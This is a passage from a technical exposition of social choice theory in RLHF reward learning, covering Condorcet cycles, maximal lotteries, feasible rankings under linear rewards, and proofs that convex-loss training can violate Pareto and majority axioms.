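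The assumption also fits actual practice only loosely. OpenAI's labelers ranked several responses to each prompt, and if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, no cycle can arise and the "majority" is just that person. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. Single labels from different people on similar pairs presumably act much like repeated labels on one pair, which would bring back something closer to the Borda rule. These limits are easy to miss when later work cites the result as showing that RLHF is consistent with majorities, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) does in a one-sentence summary.

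### What a single score loses in a cycle

Majority labels don't help when the majorities form a cycle. With the rankings $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, each majority is two-thirds, so each of the three reward gaps would have to be $\ln 2$ to match the voters' shares. Dong and colleagues point out that the gaps would then add up to $3 \ln 2$, about 2.08, while the sum of reward differences around any loop is always zero:

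$$(r(a) - r(b)) + (r(b) - r(c)) + (r(c) - r(a)) = 0.$$

The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true shares. More data cannot close this gap. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss into one part due to responses that its features cannot distinguish and another due to preferences that no set of scores can match. When each response has its own score, only the second part remains.

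Such a mismatch can occur without a majority cycle. The five-voter profile has a majority ranking, but no rewards reproduce its shares, because $b$ would have to be infinitely far above $c$ while $a$ stayed close to both.

In a less symmetrical cycle, the reward must contradict at least one majority and may contradict more. In the 23-voter profile of Conitzer and colleagues, the Borda scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 20, 24 and 25, so Bradley–Terry training returns the ranking $cba$, which reverses two of the three majorities.

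### Choosing a lottery instead

Another option is to skip the reward and choose a probability for each response directly. The maximal lottery, which Kreweras introduced and Fishburn developed, does this using the margins of the pairwise votes. Let $M(x, y)$ be the share of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

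$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\, q(y)\, M(x,y) \geq 0.$$

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a two-player game like rock–paper–scissors, where each player picks a response and the payoff is the margin. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. In the 23-voter profile, $a$ beats $b$ by 1 vote, $b$ beats $c$ by 3, and $c$ beats $a$ by 7. The maximal lottery chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11. Against $a$, for example, it loses by 1 vote when it chooses $b$ (probability 7/11) and wins by 7 votes when it chooses $c$ (probability 1/11), so its expected margin is zero. The lottery chooses $c$ least often, although Bradley–Terry training ranks $c$ first.

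*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. They then look for the policy (the language model's probabilities over responses) that maximizes its worst-case chance of producing the preferred response against any other policy. Halpern and colleagues explain that for one prompt with finitely many responses, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is exactly the maximal lottery. With open-ended text, training can only approach this solution, by repeatedly improving the model against opponents built from versions of itself.

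If every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, a maximal lottery never chooses $b$. This is because $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every response, and strictly better against $a$ and $b$ themselves, so a lottery that gave $b$ any probability would lose to one that gave that probability to $a$ instead. PMC doesn't apply directly, because the output isn't a ranking. When a majority ranking exists, the lottery always chooses the top response but doesn't rank the rest. That is enough for a chatbot that needs one answer, but not for a developer who wants to filter or compare many responses.

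The margins are hard to estimate in practice. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of lottery to choose among AI agents for a given task. Each annotator sees only a few of the agents, and errors in the estimated margins carry over to the lottery, so the paper adds a correction that makes the lottery less sensitive to those errors. Another problem, noted by Halpern and colleagues, is that near-copies can affect a maximal lottery however close they are, although exact copies do not.

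Xiao and colleagues prefer a proportional lottery, because a model that always gives the majority's choice ignores everyone else. They propose an axiom, group preference matching, whose target they approximate by the share of voters who rank each response first. Standard RLHF does not generally meet it. For the five-voter profile, the methods lead to very different behaviour, assuming equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$ for the Bradley–Terry rewards:

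| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| First-place shares | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Only the Bradley–Terry policy produces $c$, which every voter ranks below $b$. The rewards satisfy PO, which only requires $b$ to score higher than $c$, but at this $\beta$ the policy still produces $c$ in about one reply in nine.

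## How a linear reward limits the possible rankings

When every response has its own score, any ranking is possible. Computing the scores from features of the responses can rule some rankings out.

### The linear social choice model

Ge and colleagues describe each candidate $c$ by a feature vector $x_c$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. A parameter vector $\theta$ contains one weight for each feature, and the reward is the inner product of the two:

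$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}.$$

Suppose one feature records whether a reply contains a joke and another whether it contains a warning. A linear reward then assigns 0 to a reply with neither, $\theta_1$ to a reply with only a joke, $\theta_2$ to a reply with only a warning, and $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ to a reply with both.

A ranking is *feasible* if some $\theta$ produces it without ties. In this model, an aggregation rule must output a feasible ranking. Ge and colleagues also assume that the voters' rankings are feasible. Each voter has a parameter vector, unknown to the developer, and submits the ranking that vector produces.

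The assumption about voters limits the preferences they can have. A voter who prefers a joke to a plain reply must also prefer a joke and a warning to a warning alone, because the joke adds $\theta_1$ either way. Someone who likes jokes but finds them tasteless next to a warning doesn't fit the model. Adding a third feature that equals 1 only when a reply contains both a joke and a warning would let the model represent this preference. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out, the model is linear in the chosen features, not in the raw attributes of the outcome.

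### How well real reward models fit the description

Developers can build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a new layer trained to output a single number. The vector that enters this layer is the feature vector, or *embedding*, and the layer's weights are $\theta$. If developers freeze everything else, the reward is exactly linear. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) also assumes a known, fixed embedding.

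Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the embedding along with the final layer, and they regard the linear model as a convenient special case. A reward trained this way is still linear in the final features, but training can change those features and so make new rankings feasible.

The assumption about voters is harder to defend. Hollender and Kraiczy support it with the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a model's embedding. If harmlessness is such a direction, a principle that ranks responses by harmlessness is a linear voter. They think the assumption is more realistic for a few principles than for many human raters. Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can test it without collecting complete rankings.

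### Counting the feasible rankings

Candidate $a$ has a higher reward than $b$ exactly when $\langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle > 0$. The parameter vectors that give them equal rewards form a hyperplane through the origin (a line with two features, a plane with three), perpendicular to $x_a - x_b$. Candidate $a$ ranks higher for parameter vectors on one side of this hyperplane, and $b$ ranks higher for those on the other.

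With $m$ candidates there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and their hyperplanes cut the space of parameter vectors into cones. Every $\theta$ inside a cone produces the same ranking, and different cones produce different rankings. *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (2021) calls these rankings sweep permutations. A line or plane perpendicular to $\theta$ that sweeps across the candidates' feature vectors meets them in order of reward.

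For the plain reply, the joke and the warning, the three lines are $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. They make six cones, so all six rankings are feasible. A fourth reply with both features creates three more pairs but only one new line, because a joke changes the reward by the same amount with or without a warning, and vice versa. The four lines make eight cones, so only 8 of the 24 rankings are feasible. If the fourth reply had slightly different features, there would be six separate lines and 12 feasible rankings.

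With a single feature, far fewer rankings are feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues place three candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A positive $\theta$ gives $cba$ and a negative one gives $abc$, so the other four rankings are infeasible. If the feature is the number of examples in a reply, no linear reward can rank a reply with one example above both a reply with none and a reply with two. Adding the square of that number as a second feature makes all six rankings feasible. For instance, $\theta = (2.2, -1)$ gives rewards of 0, 1.2 and 0.4, which ranks $b$ first.

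Thomas Cover worked out the exact count in 1967 for feature vectors with no special alignments. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, restate his result, because a language model's final layer ranks possible next words by linear scores too. If $Q(m, d)$ is the number of feasible rankings, then

$$Q(m, d) = Q(m-1, d) + (m-1)\,Q(m-1, d-1),$$

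with $Q(m, 1) = 2$ and $Q(2, d) = 2$. The formula describes what happens when a new candidate joins $m-1$ others. There are already $Q(m-1, d)$ cones. The new candidate can tie with each of the others, which adds $m-1$ hyperplanes, and each of these splits $Q(m-1, d-1)$ cones in two.

| Candidates | Features | Feasible rankings | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
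| 7 | 3 | 352 | 5,040 |
| 9 | 3 | 1,094 | 362,880 |
| 9 | 8 | 362,880 | 362,880 |

Ge and colleagues give an upper bound of $m^{O(d)}$ on the number of feasible rankings of $m$ items with $d$ features, so the exponent is at most a constant times $d$. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) shows that, for fixed $d$, the largest possible number of feasible rankings grows with an exponent proportional to $d$. The number of all rankings, $m!$, grows much faster. For 32,000 items and 400 features, Finlayson and colleagues calculate about $10^{2608}$ feasible rankings out of roughly $10^{130271}$.

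When $m = d + 2$, Cover's formula implies that a fraction $2/m$ of the rankings are infeasible, which is half of them for four candidates and 0.3 percent for 770. Most rankings become infeasible only as the number of candidates grows further beyond the number of features. Nasipuri and colleagues' claim that most rankings are unavailable whenever $m > d + 1$ is therefore too strong.

### Testing a ranking

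To test whether the ranking $c_1 \succ c_2 \succ \dots \succ c_m$ is feasible, Ge and colleagues use a linear program. It looks for a $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\langle \theta, x_{c_k} \rangle \geq \langle \theta, x_{c_{k+1}} \rangle + 1 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, m-1.$$

The required gap of 1 rules out ties. It excludes no feasible ranking, because multiplying $\theta$ by a large enough number widens every gap without changing the order. For the candidates at 0, 1 and 2, the ranking $bca$ requires $\theta \geq 2\theta + 1$ and $2\theta \geq 1$. The first condition gives $\theta \leq -1$ and the second gives $\theta \geq 1/2$, so the ranking is infeasible.

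Computers solve linear programs efficiently, so the test is practical even though listing all feasible rankings usually isn't. Finlayson and colleagues solved similar programs, with 100,352 items and 4,096 features, in two to three minutes each.

### A Condorcet winner that cannot come first

The majority ranking can be infeasible even when every individual ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues show this with seven candidates and three features. Six candidates lie on the axes at distance 1 from the origin, with $c_1^+$ at $(1,0,0)$, $c_1^-$ at $(-1,0,0)$, and $c_2^\pm$ and $c_3^\pm$ placed likewise on the other two axes. The seventh, $a^*$, lies at $(1/4, 1/4, 1/4)$.

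There are three voters, and each cares mainly about one feature. Voter 1 gives the first feature a weight of 1, voter 2 the second, and voter 3 the third. Of a voter's other two features, the earlier one gets weight $2\varepsilon$ and the later one $\varepsilon$, for some positive $\varepsilon$ below $1/5$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, voter 1 has the parameter vector $(1, 0.2, 0.1)$ and gives $c_1^+$ a reward of 1, $a^*$ 0.325, $c_2^+$ 0.2 and $c_3^+$ 0.1. The full rankings are:

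| Place | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c_1^+$ | $c_2^+$ | $c_3^+$ | $a^*$ |
| 2 | $a^*$ | $a^*$ | $a^*$ | $c_1^+$ |
| 3 | $c_2^+$ | $c_1^+$ | $c_1^+$ | $c_2^+$ |
| 4 | $c_3^+$ | $c_3^+$ | $c_2^+$ | $c_3^+$ |
| 5 | $c_3^-$ | $c_3^-$ | $c_2^-$ | $c_3^-$ |
| 6 | $c_2^-$ | $c_1^-$ | $c_1^-$ | $c_2^-$ |
| 7 | $c_1^-$ | $c_2^-$ | $c_3^-$ | $c_1^-$ |

Every voter ranks $a^*$ second, and each has a different favourite. So $a^*$ beats each favourite by two votes to one and the other candidates by three to nil, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But no linear reward can put it first. For any $\theta$ other than zero,

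$$r_\theta(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{4}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3) \leq \tfrac{3}{4} \max_i |\theta_i| < \max_i |\theta_i|,$$

and one of the six candidates on the axes has a reward of exactly $\max_i |\theta_i|$. Geometrically, $a^*$ lies inside the solid whose corners are the other six candidates, and a linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner.

The loss in this example is small because Voter 1's ranking is feasible and differs from the majority ranking on only one pair, $a^*$ and $c_1^+$. A fourth feature that equals 1 for $a^*$ and 0 for the rest would make the majority ranking feasible, but a feature that only identifies one response doesn't help score new ones. The same problem limits the individual adjustments, called slack, that Nasipuri and colleagues add to linear rewards.

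Candidates that can never come first are probably rare in practice. Finlayson and colleagues cite results that in high dimensions nearly all points in a random set are likely to be corners, even when there are far more points than dimensions. Longer orders are harder to obtain. In their simulations with 10,000 random points in 100 dimensions, a randomly chosen order for the top 9 places was usually feasible, but one for the top 16 usually was not. Real embeddings are not random, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

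### Why only PMC needs a proviso

If PMC required a rule to output the majority ranking whenever one exists, no linear rule could satisfy it in the seven-candidate example, so the axiom couldn't distinguish better linear rules from worse ones. Ge and colleagues require the majority ranking only when it is feasible, so their version of PMC requires nothing in the example, not even that $a^*$ come second.

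PO needs no such condition if the voters are linear, because any voter's ranking contains all the unanimous preferences and is feasible by assumption. Averaging the voters' parameter vectors also works. If $\langle \theta_i, x_a - x_b \rangle$ is positive for every voter $i$, it is also positive for the average of the $\theta_i$. A developer who has complete rankings could use the linear program to find a suitable vector for each voter and then average these vectors.

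This procedure always satisfies PO, but the resulting ranking may not be good. In the seven-candidate example, averaging the three voters' vectors puts $a^*$ fourth, although every voter ranks it second and a majority prefers it to each other candidate.

PO can be impossible when voters' rankings don't come from linear rewards. If every voter submits $bca$ for the three candidates on a line, PO requires that ranking, but no linear reward produces it. A method that guarantees PO for linear rewards, such as the voting rule LCPO that Ge and colleagues propose, therefore depends on the assumption that voters are linear, or a similar assumption.

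### A certificate of conflict

When a set of preferences is infeasible, it helps to know which of them conflict. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a set of required preferences, such as all the majority preferences in a profile. Nasipuri and colleagues call it linearly realisable if some $\theta$ gives $\langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle > 0$ for every preference for $a$ over $b$ in $\mathcal{P}$. By Gordan's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities, such a $\theta$ exists unless there are nonnegative weights $\mu_{ab}$, not all zero, with

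$$\sum_{(a,b) \in \mathcal{P}} \mu_{ab}\,(x_a - x_b) = 0.$$

Such weights rule out a suitable $\theta$ because taking the inner product of both sides with $\theta$ would make a sum of nonnegative numbers, at least one of them positive, equal to zero. The theorem adds that such weights exist whenever no $\theta$ works, so they provide a certificate that the preferences conflict.

Nasipuri and colleagues interpret $\mu_{ab}$ as the amount flowing along the arrow from $a$ to $b$ in the majority graph. The condition then becomes $\sum_a \nu_a x_a = 0$, where $\nu_a$ is the flow out of $a$ minus the flow into it, and they call such a flow *feature-balanced*. For the ranking $bca$ on the line, sending one unit from $b$ to $a$ and one from $b$ to $c$ gives a feature-balanced flow, because $b$ is the midpoint of $a$ and $c$. In the seven-candidate example, one such flow sends $3/8$ from $a^*$ to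 $c_1^+$, $1/4$ each to $c_2^+$ and $c_3^+$, and $1/8$ to $c_1^-$. No linear reward can therefore strictly satisfy all four of these preferences, whatever the voters think about the remaining pairs.

A flow around a Condorcet cycle has $\nu_a = 0$ for every candidate, so it is balanced whatever the features are. If there are at most $d + 1$ candidates in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these circular flows are the only balanced ones. Any preferences without a cycle are then linearly realisable, and every ranking is feasible. A linear reward can then produce any reward differences, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out for three non-collinear candidates in a plane. The Bradley–Terry fit is therefore the same as with free scores, so it follows the Borda rule and satisfies PO.

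### One prompt or many

Nine responses to a single prompt are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of features in a typical embedding. If the model had to rank only these nine, a linear reward could normally produce any ranking of them.

The restriction matters because the same $\theta$ scores the responses to every prompt. In one experiment, Nasipuri and colleagues used 500 questions with four statements each and 768 features. Four statements in general position give three independent differences between feature vectors, so 500 questions give 1,500 differences, of which at most 768 can be independent. Some combination of rankings, one for each question, must therefore be infeasible, even though each ranking is feasible by itself. Real training sets, such as the one Ouyang and colleagues used, contain many more prompts.

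### Richer features and Condorcet cycles

Developers can respond by using richer features, but no features can turn a Condorcet cycle into a ranking. Dong and colleagues study how these two limits interact. In their model, the reward can be any function of the embedding, not just a linear one, so the embedding restricts the reward only by giving some responses the same features and therefore the same score.

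They compare a reward's average loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ with the loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ of a model that predicts every pair's true preference share. For embeddings of increasing dimension $d$, and rewards whose gaps are not too large, they prove that

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* \geq 2 e_d + \frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\, \bar{P}_d^{\delta}.$$

Here $e_d$ is the average squared error from replacing each preference share with the average over all pairs that the model cannot distinguish from it. $\bar{P}_d^{\delta}$ is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least $1/2 + \delta$, and $\ell_\delta = \ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}$. If each embedding keeps all the distinctions made by the one before, $e_d$ never increases with $d$. The cycle probability is zero when the model cannot distinguish any of the responses, and Dong and colleagues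 prove a lower bound on it that never decreases with $d$.

They conclude that an embedding of intermediate size may be best, because richer features can reduce the part of the loss due to indistinguishable responses but increase the part due to inconsistent preferences. In their experiments with jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, both effects appeared as the dimension rose, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

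If a richer embedding keeps every distinction the coarser one makes, any reward that depends on the coarser features can also be written as a function of the richer ones. So with unlimited data, perfect fitting and no limit on the reward gaps, richer features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, and the theorem does not show otherwise. The intermediate optimum in the experiments presumably comes from limited data or imperfect fitting.

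In the three-response cycle with two-thirds majorities, for example, the best reward gives all three responses the same score whether the embedding merges two of them or separates all three. The excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but it counts entirely as lost information in the first and entirely as inconsistency in the second.

Dong and colleagues also model training in rounds, where each new reward shifts the data towards responses it scores highly. They prove that this shift can raise or lower either $e_d$ or the frequency of cycles, and that the process can settle only when every response still in the data has the same reward.

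## Why minimising a convex loss breaks both axioms

Even when some linear reward satisfies both axioms on a profile, training can produce one that satisfies neither. Ge and colleagues prove this for the Bradley–Terry loss and most other convex losses, using an example with six candidates and two features.

### The theorem

Suppose a rule receives complete rankings and chooses the parameter vector $\theta$ that minimises

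$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} w_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function that is never negative. If no $\theta$ attains the minimum, the rule outputs a ranking whose parameter vectors come arbitrarily close to it. Ge and colleagues show that the rule fails both PO and PMC if $\ell$ meets two conditions:

- For some $x$, $\ell(x)$ is lower than $\ell(0)$.
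- $\ell$ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

The first condition means that a tie does not give a comparison its lowest possible loss. It excludes $\max(0, x)$, for which $\theta = 0$ is optimal whatever the voters' preferences, so every ranking counts as an acceptable output. Convexity means that each further unit of reward gap in the wrong direction adds at least as much loss as the unit before. The Bradley–Terry loss, the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 + x)$, the exponential loss $e^x$ and the squared loss $(1 + x)^2$ all meet both conditions. A loss that counts the wrongly ordered pairs is not convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

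The proof needs only one bad instance, so the theorem doesn't say how often training goes wrong.

### Three candidates and their near-copies

Put candidate $a$ at $(2,1)$, $b$ at $(1,1)$ and $c$ at $(0,0)$. Two thirds of the voters rank them $abc$ and the rest rank them $cba$. Every pair splits two to one, so the Bradley–Terry fit spaces the rewards evenly, with $c$ at 0, $b$ at some value $t$ and $a$ at $2t$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

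$$\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = \tfrac{4}{3},$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ as before. The solution is $t \approx 0.47$. The first feature already takes the evenly spaced values 2, 1 and 0, so the optimal parameter vector is about $(0.47, 0)$, with no weight on the second feature.

Now add a near-copy of each candidate, for some small $\varepsilon > 0$ and some $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$a' = (2 - \varepsilon,\, 1), \qquad b' = (1 - \varepsilon,\, 1), \qquad c' = (-\varepsilon,\, \delta\varepsilon).$$

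The larger group ranks the six candidates $a, a', b, b', c', c$, and the smaller group ranks them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. The groups disagree about every pair except one, since both prefer $c'$ to $c$. The difference between the rewards of $c'$ and $c$ is

$$r_\theta(c') - r_\theta(c) = \varepsilon(\delta\theta_2 - \theta_1).$$

At $\theta = (0.47, 0)$ this is $-0.47\varepsilon < 0$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the copies barely move the optimum, so the fitted reward ranks $c$ above $c'$, which violates PO. The rule also violates PMC, because it doesn't return the larger group's ranking, which is the majority ranking.

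With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the optimum is about $(0.42, 0.09)$:

| Candidate | Features | Place for two thirds | Place for one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The fitted model agrees with the majority on 14 of the 15 pairs. It disagrees on the only pair where the voters are unanimous, giving their preference a probability of 49 percent.

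### A slip in the published proof

Both groups' rankings must be feasible, so the proof gives a parameter vector for each. The vector $(-1, 0)$ works for the smaller group. For the larger group, Ge and colleagues use $(1, 1)$ and state that $c'$ then has reward $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$. The correct value is $-(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, which puts $c'$ below $c$, so $(1, 1)$ does not produce the ranking they need.

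A vector produces the larger group's ranking only if $\theta_1$ is positive and $\theta_2$ is greater than $\theta_1/\delta$. When $\delta = 1/2$, the vector $(1, 3)$ works. It gives $a, a', b, b', c', c$ the rewards $5$, $5 - \varepsilon$, $4$, $4 - \varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/2$ and $0$, which are in the right order. For any other $\delta$ between 0 and 1, $(1, 2/\delta)$ works, so the theorem still holds. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the proof contains an incorrect value of $\theta$ and that the result holds once this is corrected.

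### The argument for other losses

For Bradley–Terry, the example works with any majority short of unanimity, because the optimal weight on the second feature is always zero in the three-candidate problem. Losses such as the hinge loss can have several optima, so the general proof must cover all of them. Ge and colleagues show that for every loss in the theorem's main case, there is a majority share for which every optimum scores $a$ above $b$ by at least some fixed amount. This keeps $\theta_1$ away from zero and bounds $\theta_2$ from above, so a small enough $\delta$ makes $\delta\theta_2 - \theta_1$ negative at every optimum.

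The proof then adds the copies. If $\varepsilon = 0$, each copy coincides with its original, and the total loss is four times the three-candidate loss plus the constant $3\ell(0)$, so the set of optima is unchanged. Berge's maximum theorem implies that the optima stay near this set when $\varepsilon$ is slightly above zero, so $c$ remains above $c'$.

The remaining losses are lower than $\ell(0)$ only when $x$ is positive. With these, the rule lowers its loss by getting a comparison wrong, and it fails both axioms with two candidates and one voter.

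### What the unanimous preference would require

The features tie the order of $c'$ and $c$ to the other rewards. Since every linear reward satisfies

$$r(c') - r(c) = \varepsilon\big[\delta\,(r(b) - r(c)) - (1 + \delta)(r(a) - r(b))\big],$$

when $\delta = 1/2$ it can put $c'$ above $c$ only if the gap between $b$ and $c$ is more than three times the gap between $a$ and $b$. Under the vector $(1,3)$ the gaps are 4 and 1. The Bradley–Terry fit makes them roughly equal, because $a$ beats $b$ by the same two-to-one margin as $b$ beats $c$.

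The preference for $c'$ over $c$ is thus evidence about the sizes of the other gaps, but the loss gives it little weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, moving to the best reward that does not put $c$ above $c'$ would lower the loss on that pair by about 0.02 and raise the loss on the other 14 pairs by about 0.05. If each candidate had its own score, training could raise the score of $c'$ and barely change the others.

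### A limited budget

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of $\theta$. If all the voters shared the larger group's ranking, there would be no such limit. Training could multiply $(1,3)$ by ever larger numbers, and the loss on every pair, including $c'$ and $c$, would approach zero. Disagreement limits $\theta$ because, when voters dispute a pair with reward gap $x$, the total loss contains both $\ln(1 + e^{-x})$ and $\ln(1 + e^{x})$, and one of these grows without bound as the gap widens in either direction. If the feature differences between disputed pairs span the feature space, a very long $\theta$ always gives a large loss.

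To show what such a limit does, Hollender and Kraiczy impose one directly on a problem with a single voter. Suppose the voter's parameter vector is $(0.5, 1)$, and the candidates are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.1, 0.1)$. The voter's rewards for them are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter's ranking is $acb$. If $\theta$ must have length 1, the Bradley–Terry losses are:

| Parameter vector | Gap, a over b | Gap, a over c | Gap, c over b | Total loss |
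|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's own direction | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| Best vector of length 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 1.34 |

The voter's own direction ranks all three pairs correctly but has a higher loss than the best vector, which points almost entirely along the first feature. The vector with the lowest loss widens the two large gaps in reward and reverses the small one, between $b$ and $c$. These two candidates are so close together that no vector of length 1 can separate their rewards much, so the loss on that pair stays near $\ln 2$ whichever one ranks higher.

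Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a budget. Comparisons with long difference vectors, or in directions that occur often in the data, have the most influence on how training allocates it. Developers also impose such budgets deliberately, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. A linear reward can then reverse a preference even when all the data come from one consistent annotator.

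Giving each pair to just one annotator does not remove the limit either. In the six-candidate example, the difference between $a$ and $b$ is the same vector as the difference between $a'$ and $b'$. If one annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ and another prefers $b'$ to $a'$, they haven't disagreed about any pair. But a linear reward must give both pairs the same gap, so the two labels act like opposite votes on a single pair. Xiao and colleagues showed that training with one label per pair satisfies PMC, but they assumed that each response had its own score, so their result doesn't carry over.

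### Polynomial rewards

A more flexible reward, such as one with squares and products of the features, does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still fail both PO and PMC. Their theorem covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The failure can occur with only two features and three voters, two of them identical.

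The simplest version of their construction uses a polynomial of degree 1, which is a linear reward plus a constant. Let the first feature be helpfulness and the second harmlessness, and let each principle rank responses by its own feature. Helpfulness has two thirds of the weight. For the Bradley–Terry loss and a tiny $\delta$, the candidates and their fitted rewards are approximately:

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
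|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | δ | δ | −2δ |
| $c_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_2$ | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.52 |
| $c_3$ | 1.88 | −2.76 | 0.88 |

Response $c_0$ is more helpful and more harmless than $c_1$, but it gets the lower reward. The optimal reward is close to $-x-y$, where $x$ is helpfulness and $y$ is harmlessness, so it penalises both qualities that the principles favour. This happens because, when two responses are far apart, the more helpful one is always less harmless. Training can therefore reproduce the right gaps among these responses by rewarding harm, and the only pair that would reveal the mistake is too close together to affect the loss much. The example also shows that four candidates are enough for a violation.

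The construction for degree $d$ uses $d(d+1) + 2$ candidates, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy first put $c_0$ and $c_1$ at the same point and work out the rewards that would be best if every location had its own score. They then place the other candidates, $d+1$ on each of $d$ parallel lines, so that $-x-y$ gives each one exactly its best reward.

No other polynomial of degree $d$ that is zero at $c_1$ can do the same. If one did, its difference from $-x-y$ would be zero at every candidate. A polynomial of degree $d$ with $d+1$ zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference would be a constant times the product of $d$ linear factors, one for each line. The difference is also zero at $c_1$, which is on none of the lines, so the constant must be zero. Therefore $-x-y$ is the only optimum, up to an added constant. If $c_0$ moves a tiny distance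 in the direction both voters like, the optimum stays close to $-x-y$ and still ranks $c_0$ below $c_1$.

For every polynomial degree, there is a set of candidates on which the learned reward fails, but for any given set, a high enough degree avoids the failure. A polynomial of degree 7 can assign any rewards to eight distinct points, so on the eight-candidate instance for degree 2, it would fit as well as free scores and respect the unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that enlarging the reward class does not help.

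### Neural networks with one hidden layer

Hollender and Kraiczy also prove a result for small neural networks. These compute

$$f(x, y) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i \max(0,\; a_i x + b_i y + \eta_i),$$

where $d$ is now the network's width, the number of units in its single hidden layer. Such functions, called ReLU networks, consist of flat pieces that meet along straight creases, one for each unit. For every width of at least 2, there is a finite bound on the parameters for which training can fail PO. The assumptions about the loss are the same as for polynomials.

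The strategy is again to choose a target function that gives all candidates, including two that coincide, their best rewards, and to ensure that any optimal network matches it near the coinciding pair. The target depends only on $x + y$ and has $d$ sloping strips with slopes $-1, -M, \ldots, -M^{d-1}$ for a suitable $M > 1$. Each strip contains many candidates, no three of them on a line. The creases of a network with $d$ units divide the plane into at most $1 + d + d(d-1)/2$ regions. If a strip contains three times that many candidates, at least three must fall in the same region. Three points that are not on a line determine a flat piece, so an optimal network must reproduce all $d$ slopes.

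With only $d$ units, this forces every crease to run parallel to the strips. Counting the creases shows that none can lie near the coinciding pair, so the output of every optimal network falls as $x + y$ rises near that pair. Moving the two candidates slightly apart, so that both voters prefer the same one, produces the violation. The construction needs 27 candidates for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10.

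The theorem covers only the failure of PO, but the same instance also violates PMC. Voters with more than half the weight share one ranking, which a network of width 2 can represent, yet every optimal network reverses a pair in that ranking. The bound on the parameters ensures that an optimal network exists. The proof also works for any larger finite bound, although the two candidates may then have to be closer together. It does not cover networks with unbounded parameters.

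Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar failures occur for networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen embeddings, and for transformers of a fixed architecture, again with suitable bounds on the parameters. The proof for one hidden layer relies on describing in detail where the creases can go, which is much harder for a deep network. It also concerns networks that reach the lowest possible loss, and training a large model may stop before reaching it.

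### How contrived the examples are

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their examples look artificial, with two blocs that agree only about one pair of near-copies, but some features of these examples matter less than they seem to.

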